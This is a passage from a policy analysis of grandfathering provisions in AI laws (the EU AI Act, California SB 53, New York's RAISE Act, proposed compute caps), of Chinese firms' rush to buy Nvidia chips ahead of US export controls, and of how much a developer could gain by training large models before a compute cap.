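| California, transparency report | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026, by implication | Deployment | A substantial modification |
| New York, transparency report | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, by implication | Deployment | A substantial modification |

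*Treatment of existing models and systems in the EU, California and New York. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.*

### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), providers that placed a model on the EU market before then have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. That deadline remains in the current text, as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

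The exemption depends on when the provider placed the model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the provider first supplies the model in the EU, for example as a download, in a chatbot or through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). Copying the model onto a customer's own computers also counts, as does using it internally for work that is essential to a service for others. A developer could therefore have qualified for the exemption without a full public launch. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

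A training run in progress on 2 August 2025 did not qualify. Providers that had trained, were training or planned to train a model above 10^25 FLOP for later release had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission invited providers that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration to providers that had not yet placed such a model on the market.

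Providers of new models also had a year without penalties. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The provider of a model released in September 2025 had to meet the duties at once but risked no fine until the following August. If it had released the model two months earlier, in July 2025, it would have had until August 2027 to comply, which meant another year without the risk of a fine.

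The exemption also covers later versions of a model, within limits that depend on who makes the changes. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model, even after release. If a developer released a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in July 2025 and then used another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it, total training compute would triple, but the Commission would still treat it as the same model, with the same 2027 deadline. Only a model from a new main training run would have to comply at once.

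If another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP in this example, the Commission normally regards that company as the provider of the modified model. Because the original was above 10^25 FLOP, the company would then have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for the riskiest models. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final guidelines made explicit that the one-third rule does not apply to the original provider.

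The Commission defined a model so broadly because developers merge, compress and retrain models in so many ways that it is hard to tell when a modified model counts as a new one. The broad definition also makes the rules stricter for models already subject to them, since their providers must keep assessing the risks of every later version. But it also extends the exemption for older models to their later versions, and the more a developer can improve a model after release, the less its capability on the cutoff date matters.

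Under the Commission's method of counting compute, a developer that builds a new model from an old model's weights must count the compute that produced those weights, but one that trains a new model to imitate an old model's answers (a technique called distillation) need not count the compute used to train the old model. If a cap used the same counting rule, developers could also use a grandfathered model to help train successors that stayed below the limit.

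### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, the products that companies build around models. It classes some as high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and others because they are safety components in certain regulated products. Duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

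The postponement also enlarged the exemption, because Article 111(2) exempts systems that were on the market or in use before the duties apply. A company that first sold a listed system in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but is now exempt unless it significantly changes the design or intends the system for public authorities.

The cutoff is easy to meet because, according to a recital of the amending law, a company that lawfully sells a single unit in time may keep selling units of the same type and model without new duties, as long as the design stays the same. The recital's term for this is a "grace period", although for most private customers it has no end date. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had a similar effect on warhead designs that had already passed their tests.

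Software changes more often than warheads do, so many systems may soon lose their exemption. How soon depends on which changes count as significant. Companies may also put off improvements to keep the exemption, as some owners of old American power plants did.

Lawmakers were less generous with the duty to mark AI-generated content. Providers of systems already on the market got four months, until 2 December 2026, to adapt without disrupting the market. The original proposal gave them until 2 February 2027, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Providers also had little time to rush new systems to market to qualify for the extra months. The law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the cutoff of 2 August, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

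The Act's exemption for existing high-risk systems does not extend to practices the Act bans outright, so those bans apply to existing systems too. Since the 2026 amendments, they have covered systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans are the part of the Act that most resembles a cap, and in writing them lawmakers were willing to make companies withdraw or change products they already sold.

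### American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule has no separate cutoff date, but limiting it to "new" models has much the same effect. A developer that deployed a model in December 2025 doesn't have to publish a report unless it later modifies the model substantially, but one that finished training in 2025 and waited until January to deploy does.

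Other duties in the law apply to the company as a whole, including its older models. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. An analysis by the California Legislature describes this framework as covering the developer's frontier models in general. A large developer that releases a model early therefore avoids one report but is still subject to the law.

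New York's RAISE Act works in nearly the same way from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original law on 19 December 2025, just over a year before that date, and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment added the rule on new and substantially modified models (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended law uses California's threshold and requires the report when a developer deploys the model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

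Large developers have some say in when the exemption ends. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, their safety frameworks must explain, among other things, how they decide whether they have modified a model enough to require a new report. Cooley reports that New York copied these framework requirements from California. A developer that sets a high threshold could release many improvements without a new report, although it would have to publish the threshold. The frameworks must also address catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally, so keeping a model unreleased does not take it outside the law.

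CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describes an older California law that required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data by 1 January 2026. The law applies to every system released since 1 January 2022, so no developer could avoid the duty by releasing a system in 2025.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed some safety duties before training began. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out those duties, annual outside audits, and a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models completely. Because developers can't take precautions before a training run that has already started, pre-training duties tend to exempt runs in progress as well as finished models, unless the law adds duties that apply later. A developer rushing to avoid the pre-training duties would only have to start a run by the deadline, which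 is much easier than finishing and releasing a model.

### Proposed caps

The House version of the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced would pause both the release of new models and training at or above 10^25 operations, so a developer in the middle of such a run would probably have to stop, however much it had already spent.

The bill would also keep finished but unreleased models off the market, so developers would have a reason to release models early as well as train them early. A company that expected the bill to pass might shorten its safety tests to release a model before the pause. Congress would probably debate such a bill for months, so developers would have some warning even if the pause began the day it became law. The bill would also need to define deployment clearly. If the word meant only supplying customers, a developer could still use a finished model internally, for instance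 to write software or help train other models.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a draft international agreement. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the American bill. The draft is meant to stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications.

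Existing models would matter more under a limit that low than under the American bill. The most capable models in use were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so any new model would be limited to a small fraction of their compute. The draft also prohibits using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. A developer with a model of 10^26 FLOP could therefore add at most 0.1% to its training compute in any one run, whereas the Commission lets the original provider add any amount without losing its exemption. The draft would not stop the developer from using or selling the existing model unchanged.

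### Why lawmakers exempt existing models

Stavins gives three reasons why environmental rules are often stricter for new equipment than for old. Building a new plant to a higher standard often costs less than converting an old one. Changing the rules for people who have already invested also seems unfair. And existing plants have owners who can lobby, while the owners of future plants may not exist yet.

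The argument about cost is strong for duties such as those in the EU. A provider may have discarded its records of old training data, or be unable to remove one source from a finished model without retraining it. The Commission therefore does not require retraining for older models where this is impossible, where information is missing or where retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, as long as the provider discloses and justifies the gap. This concession does not end in August 2027, so part of the EU's exemption is permanent.

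A compute cap is harder to apply to existing models, because retraining cannot reduce the compute already spent on them. The developer would have to withdraw any model over the limit. Regulators would struggle to confirm that nobody had kept a copy, and they could not recall a model whose weights anyone could already download.

Fairness and reliance on earlier law justify a narrower exemption. A company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a lawful training run can reasonably object if a later law makes the result worthless. Uncertainty about the rules can also discourage investment. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, written before the EU's duties began, argued that postponing them would give developers and companies that modify their models much-needed legal certainty, and that the exemption for older models was a partial substitute. But a company that starts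 a run after lawmakers have announced a cap has a weaker claim to have relied on the old rules, and most of the exemptions above still protect anything it releases before the rule applies.

The most important reason to exempt existing models from a cap may be to win political consent. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, and a law that switched them off would have far more opponents than one that blocked future models. Casar addressed this worry by assuring people that nobody would take away their ChatGPT. The countries with the most capable models would also be less likely to sign an international agreement that required them to give those models up.

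The strength of these arguments depends on why lawmakers want the cap. If they mainly want to slow the growth of capabilities, they can tolerate existing models whose risks people already know fairly well. If they believe any model above the limit is too dangerous to have, their concern applies equally to models trained a month before the deadline and a month after it.

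## Have AI firms already hurried to beat a rule?

Chinese technology companies have bought AI chips early because they expected the United States to stop the sales. There is no comparable evidence that developers have trained or released models early to escape a legal duty. Companies have much more to lose from an export limit, which takes away chips they badly need, than from the AI laws with cutoff dates, which mostly require reports and safety work.

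### American limits on chip sales to China

Since 2022 the US government has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. This amounts to a ban when the government grants no licences, and Fortune (2024) reported in February that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had not received one for its restricted products. The rules therefore work more like a cap on the performance of exported chips than a trigger threshold.

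| Products limited | Announced | Applied | Reported buying beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips | 26 August 2022 | 26 August 2022 | None known |
| More chips, including the A800 and H800 | 17 October 2023 | 23 October 2023 for Nvidia's main chips, 17 November for the rest | $5 billion of orders by August 2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | December 2024 | Stockpiling from early 2024 |
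| Nvidia's H20 chip | 9 April 2025 | 9 April 2025 | $12–16 billion of orders in early 2025 |

*Main American limits on sales of AI chips and memory to China. For 2022 the dates are those of the government's notice to Nvidia, which preceded the general rule.*

Nvidia had no lead time in 2022. On 26 August the US government told the company that it needed a licence, "effective immediately", to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. About $400 million in sales that quarter was potentially affected, according to Converge Digest. A general rule followed six weeks later, on 7 October. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reports that the government let Nvidia handle orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.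 This permission covered logistics and apparently did not reopen sales to Chinese customers.

Nvidia soon designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits. One of them, the A800, was an A100 with slower connections to other chips. Chinese companies therefore had a good legal alternative in early 2023, and worried mainly that they might lose it too.

### The shortened deadline of October 2023

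In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Data Center Dynamics, the companies wanted $1 billion of chips that year, including about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion in 2024. They feared that the US government would restrict the A800 too. But they also needed chips to build generative AI, and Inquirer's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023) gives that reason first. They would therefore have placed some of these orders without any threat of a limit.

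The government announced the new rule on 17 October. In a filing that day, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication and cover the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, among others. The law firm Simpson Thacher gives the effective date as 17 November in *U.S. Comprehensive Upgrade of Its Controls on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023).

Nvidia tried to use the month to deliver orders early. Lim (2023), in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the rule applied. These deliveries would have been a clear rush to beat the deadline, and Nvidia wanted them as much as its buyers did.

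On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its most important chips, which cut the lead time from 31 days to six. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), the notice covered chips above a certain processing performance that Nvidia had designed or marketed for data centres, including the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, was on the longer list of 17 October but not among the chips Nvidia named on the 23rd, so the original date presumably still applied to it.

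Reuters (2023) noted that Nvidia did not say why the government had moved the date. The government may have wanted to stop the early deliveries, but it could have had other reasons.

The Journal reported that the Chinese orders for 2024 were worth more than $5 billion and that Nvidia might have to cancel them. The report gives no figure for the deliveries Nvidia was trying to bring forward, so it is unclear how much the company could have shipped in the 25 days it lost. Most of the orders would probably have gone unfilled under the original date too. Nvidia expected no meaningful near-term loss from the faster timetable, citing strong demand elsewhere, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. The change mainly hurt the Chinese buyers, since Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else.

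Nvidia's accounts show only slight evidence of early buying. In the three months to 29 October 2023, its revenue from customers billed in China was $4.03 billion, three and a half times as much as a year earlier. But its total revenue had also tripled, and China's share was about 22%, compared with 21% in the first half of that financial year.

The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, likewise told investors that China and the other affected countries had "consistently" provided 20 to 25% of data-centre revenue, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. A chip shortage may have limited deliveries regardless of how many chips buyers ordered. After the rule took effect, China's share of data-centre revenue fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage".

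### Memory and the H20

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been stockpiling high-bandwidth memory since early that year because they expected American limits. AI chips need this memory, which stores data beside the processor and supplies it fast enough to keep the processor busy. Chinese companies can design their own processors, but in 2024 they bought much of this memory from Samsung. In the version of the report published by the Taipei Times (2024), one source said that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from the memory in the first half of the year.

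Without an earlier figure for comparison, that percentage does not show how much the companies increased their purchases. The timing is more informative, because the buying began months before the press reported a planned export package, and the government did not issue the limits until December. Buyers had most of a year to prepare, although the official lead time was less than a month.

The best-documented case is the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia launched for China in 2024 after the October 2023 rule barred the A800 and H800. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing that year in case they lost the H20 too, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. They asked for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May 2025. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion.

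Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, gave a higher total for a wider group of Chinese buyers. Adding the two figures together would probably count some orders twice.

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress complained that the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s since late January, could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. These amounts total $15.1 billion, which makes the press reports of $12 billion to $16 billion in orders believable. They also suggest that buyers received less than a third of what they wanted from Nvidia over those two quarters. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese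 customers in the quarter after the notice.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* overstates the rush by comparing $16 billion of orders with average sales of about $4.3 billion a quarter in the previous financial year. An order becomes a sale only on delivery. Nvidia's revenue from customers billed in China was $5.5 billion in the quarter of the ban, about 30% above that average. If Nvidia had also delivered the unshipped $2.5 billion and billed it there, the total would have been $8 billion, which is a large increase but nearer to double the average than four times it.

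Not all of the surge in chip orders was a response to the coming limit. techpartner.news' *Chinese firms order US$16 billion worth of new Nvidia chips* (2025) cites an earlier Reuters report that attributed the surge to demand for the cheap models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In February 2025, for instance, Tencent began adding DeepSeek to its messaging app, WeChat, and needed many more chips to serve the extra users. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of the ordering was due to current demand and how much to fear of a ban.

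The evidence of motive is still unusually direct. A Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that every major company in the sector had stockpiled H20s, adding, "After all, it wasn't banned at the time." An executive at one of their suppliers said its customers took the ban calmly because they had prepared for it.

These companies rushed to buy chips before the government had set a deadline, because they had watched it close one gap after another and expected it to close the next. A limit imposed without advance notice can therefore still cause a rush if buyers expect it, although the April 2025 limit also kept most of the ordered chips from reaching them.

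### The diffusion rule

In January 2025 the government published the "AI Diffusion" rule, which had a much longer lead time. It would have required a licence to export Nvidia's most popular data-centre chips, such as the H200 and GB200, anywhere in the world. Companies had 120 days to prepare, until mid-May. In May, before the deadline, the government announced that it would rescind the rule.

Chinese buyers rushing to order H20s were more likely trying to beat a separate limit on that chip, which came in April, than the rule due to apply in May. Tom's Hardware links the rush to the May date, but Nvidia's examples of chips in the rule's main category don't include the H20, and the buyers wanted delivery by the end of May, about two weeks after the rule was due to apply.

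Buyers in other countries had a clearer reason to hurry. It is hard to tell whether they did, because Nvidia's total revenue was growing by 69% a year and chips are often shipped somewhere other than the customer's billing address. Singapore, for example, accounted for 20% of revenue in the quarter to April 2025, but more than 99% of the controlled computing products billed there were for American customers.

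A company that paid extra to get its chips before May would have gained nothing from early delivery, since the rule never applied. The episode gave buyers a recent example of an announced limit that did not bind, though the H20 ban did take effect that same spring.

### Model releases around legal dates

The EU gave models released before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply. If developers had highly valued that extra time, we would expect a cluster of important releases in late July.

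The leading American companies' releases showed no such cluster. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower and more thorough version of an existing model, on 1 August. Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. OpenAI released GPT-5, the most widely awaited model of the year, on 7 August, less than a week too late for the exemption.

GPT-5 is the strongest evidence against a rush. OpenAI had a prominent model almost ready and needed to release it only six days earlier to qualify for the exemption. It either could not do so or did not think the exemption worth the trouble. But this evidence is weaker if GPT-5 came from the same main training run as an earlier OpenAI model, because the European Commission would then count it as a version of that model, and missing the date may have made no difference to the company. The same applies to Claude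 Opus 4.1, an update of a model that Anthropic had released in May, and to Deep Think, which gained little from being released a day before the cutoff.

The timing of releases before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 looks more suspicious. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. A developer that deployed a model before January could avoid the law's transparency report.

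But these companies already published their own reports on new models, and the law's other duties would apply to them in January regardless of what they released in December. Competition explains three releases in under four weeks at least as well as a rush to beat the law does. No developer is known to have said it chose a release date because of the California law.

New York's date of 1 January 2027 is still a few weeks away, and no release or public statement is known to be tied to it either. Developers have even less reason to hurry to beat this date, because a large model released in December 2026 would not need New York's transparency report but would need a very similar one if it were also offered in California.

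### How much the chip rush reveals about a cap

The release dates are weak evidence either way. A developer chooses a date for many reasons, such as a rival's launch, the results of safety tests or the supply of chips to serve users, and it rarely gains much by avoiding a report. The lack of a rush before August 2025 fits the view that companies ignore minor exemptions, but we can infer little from it about what they would do to keep a product that nobody could lawfully build later.

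The chip purchases are closer to that situation. Buyers were about to lose access to valuable chips but could keep the ones they already had, because the American rules restricted exports and did not disable chips in Chinese data centres. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that many large models still depended for their training on H100s and H800s that companies had bought earlier. These older chips kept their value long after the limits applied, much as a tested warhead design did after March 1976.

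A cap on training compute would still differ from an export limit, because developers would have to finish training a model before the deadline, not just buy chips. Stockpiled chips would not let them train above the cap afterwards, and training a model takes much longer than ordering chips. The chip buyers also had alternatives that a broad cap might remove, including Huawei's processors and data centres abroad. Without those alternatives, they would probably have rushed harder.

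The Chinese companies' position was also unusual because a foreign government had imposed the limits to hold them back, so they had no reason to want the limits to work. Developers under a cap set by their own government, or by an agreement that also bound their rivals, might see some benefit in it and have more to lose by openly defying its purpose. And the H20 purchases are weak evidence of how firms would respond to a training cap, because the chip is better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. Much of the 2025 stockpile probably went to serving users, which a training cap would not restrict.

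## How much could a developer gain by training before a cap?

A developer could train a model just before a cap took effect, using many times more compute than rivals could then lawfully use, and keep the model afterward. Better algorithms would gradually let rivals match it with less compute. If the developer had used ten times as much compute as the cap allows, rivals might take about seven months to three years to catch up, and longer if it had used more.

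### What a cluster can train before the deadline

Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together they perform 200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 7 × 10^24 a day. At that rate the developer would pass 10^25 FLOP, the limit in the House bill, in a day and a half.

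The largest AI data centre in February 2025 had about that capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. The record has since grown more than sevenfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, owns it.

| | 200,000 H100s | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
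| Training compute per day | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | 15 days | 2 days |
| Total after 90 days | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Total after 637 days, the lead time of the 1974 treaty | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 3 × 10^28 FLOP |

*Training compute if every chip works on one run at 40% of 10^15 operations per second.*

These figures could be too low, because an H100 works about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, and a developer that trained with those might do nearly twice as much computation. They could also be too high, because Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, so one run would probably not get every chip.

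A developer with 637 days would also be unwise to use them all for a single run. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms. The same reasoning applies to a run that must end by a deadline. A run of L years has more time to compute if L is larger, but its chips and algorithms are L years old by the end. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate r, the work done by the deadline is proportional to L × exp(−rL), which is greatest when L = 1/r.

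Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. This gives r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/r = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would be 4.6 months. Developers can make these lengths slightly longer by adding new chips partway through a run.

With 21 months available, a developer would therefore do best to spend the first year collecting chips and running trials, then train the large model at the end. The American laboratories also carried out most of their large tests in the last months before March 1976. An 8.6-month run on all of Colossus 2 would use about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, or 1,400 times the House bill's limit.

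### Growth over the lead time

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At fivefold a year, it would grow about 17-fold over a lead time of 21 months, compared with 11-fold at the low end of the interval and 23-fold at the high end.

Under these conditions, the gain keeps growing with more lead time. Three more months, about what Kissinger won by refusing a start date of 1 January 1976, would make the largest run 50% larger. In the earlier simple model of hurrying, the act had a fixed value, such as buying a truck, so extra months did not matter once the actor had time to finish.

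It is unclear whether runs are still growing at that rate, because the leading companies no longer publish their training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes data on models since 2024 as scarce. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If runs had kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest would now use nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27, about a quarter of that, for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

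There are other signs of a slowdown. Anson Ho observed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI also scaled up compute less for GPT-5 than for earlier GPT models. Those models each used roughly 100 times more compute than the last, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and another such step would have taken about 10^27 FLOP.

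The figure of 17 is therefore an extrapolation from older models. But if developers have recently chosen smaller training runs than their chips allow, they could quickly scale up before a deadline.

### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose a grandfathered model used R times as much compute as the cap allows, and that better algorithms divide the compute needed to match it by k every year. After t years, rivals need R/k^t times the cap. They can lawfully match the model once this falls to 1, which takes

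t = ln R / ln k

years. With R = 10, that is about 2.1 years if k is 3 and 1.3 years if k is 6.

Published estimates of k vary widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only the main training run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates k at about three, based on the falling price of using models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

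Studies of newer models give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests of ability into one scale, and its main method gave a figure of about six. Its direct comparisons of models with similar scores gave figures from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but the researchers considered that method "quite unreliable". Ho's best guess in 2026 was 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

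The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the international cap of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute that models released from 2023 to 2025 had used to reach each level of ability. The median decline in that compute was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author expected a decline of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

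In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift some of the compute from training to use. Both points would make the estimates too high. But the critic still thought a factor of three was too low, and predicted that the compute needed to match one recent model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

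| Yearly improvement, k | R = 10 | R = 50 | R = 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

*Years until rivals under a cap match a grandfathered model. R = 50 is Grok 4 under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and R = 1,400 is the run of 8.6 months on Colossus 2 under the same cap.*

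Grok 4 already exists, so its owner would have an advantage under such a cap even without lead time. A 17-fold increase during the lead time would add ln 17 / ln k years, or about 2.6 years if k is 3 and 1.2 years if k is 10.

### Where the formula could be wrong

The formula assumes that better algorithms help small and large runs equally, but in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that they help large runs more. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that efficiency rose roughly 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. Most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both changes help more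 as runs grow.

All of the proposed caps are far above 10^16 FLOP, so small scale would not slow capped developers' progress that much. But algorithms may still improve more slowly for everyone once training runs stop growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality adds nothing once its value exceeds the number of units of compute. With a cap of 100 units and algorithms of quality 20, a grandfathered model trained with 1,000 units has a capability of 20,000, while a model trained at the cap has 2,000. As algorithms improve, models trained at the cap can reach 100 × 100 = 10,000 but no more, so rivals never get past half the grandfathered model's capability.

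The same paper gives a reason to doubt this outcome. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A lasting cap would give them a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. They might still find this hard, because the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, according to the literature review in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

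Rivals would also catch up more slowly if the leading companies kept their advances secret, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out. Government policy could slow them too. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research into more efficient training, because otherwise developers could eventually build dangerous models below the cap. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a government would need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months. But if the restrictions worked, k would approach 1 and the grandfathered models would keep their lead almost indefinitely. Restrictions that keep a cap effective for longer therefore also increase what a developer gains by training before it.

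### What else the owner keeps

The formula assumes the grandfathered model stays fixed, but its owner may be able to keep training it. Estimates in Ho's survey suggest that a single improvement in later training typically has the same effect as using 5 to 30 times more compute in the main run. Early reasoning training had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute on some science and mathematics tests. A developer that finished a large model before the cap could apply techniques invented afterwards if the rules on modified models allowed it.

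Techniques that can be applied to old weights would help capped rivals too, so they would neither widen the gap nor close it. If half of all progress (measured in logarithms) worked equally well on old weights, only the other half would help rivals catch up. The time needed would double, from 2.1 years to 4.2 with R = 10 and k = 3.

The owner can also distill the large model, using it as a teacher for smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a larger language model, and took 3% of the compute. Under a counting rule like the European Commission's, which leaves out the teacher's compute, the owner could sell a series of lawful, low-compute models that no rival could make from scratch.

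Rivals could also benefit from distillation if they had access to the large model's answers, which MIRI mentions as one reason followers catch up quickly. The owner could make this harder by using the model only internally. Distillation alone can bring a student model close to its teacher's ability, but not much beyond it. Some of the rapid catching up in recent years may have depended on a steady supply of new, larger teachers, which a cap would end.

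A model that can do AI research would be even more valuable, because its owner could use it to find better algorithms without any large training run. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He also says that verifying that a developer has deleted every copy of a model is an unsolved problem. A government that later regretted the exemption might therefore be unable to reverse it.

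### What would limit a rush

The developer would have to rely mostly on data centres already under construction. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about 25 months to build, which is longer than the treaty's lead time. It expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest it foresees after that is Meta's Hyperion, with the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

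A cap agreed this month with a lead time of 21 months would apply from September 2028. Meta's Hyperion site would then be ready about eight months before the deadline, which is close to the best length for a training run. If Meta used the entire site to train one model, the run could reach about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. A construction delay of a few months, which is common, would eliminate much of that compute.

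Chips would also be scarce. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or about fivefold over 21 months. For the compute used in training runs to grow 17-fold in that time, developers would have to make up the difference in other ways. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but on current trends runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

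A developer could instead take chips from its other work. Final training runs account for only a minority of spending on computing for research and development, according to an Epoch AI analysis by Denain and Wu (2026). The rest includes experiments, which a developer could postpone until after the deadline, much as the AEC cancelled smaller tests to pay for large ones. The developer would then have less evidence that the large run would work.

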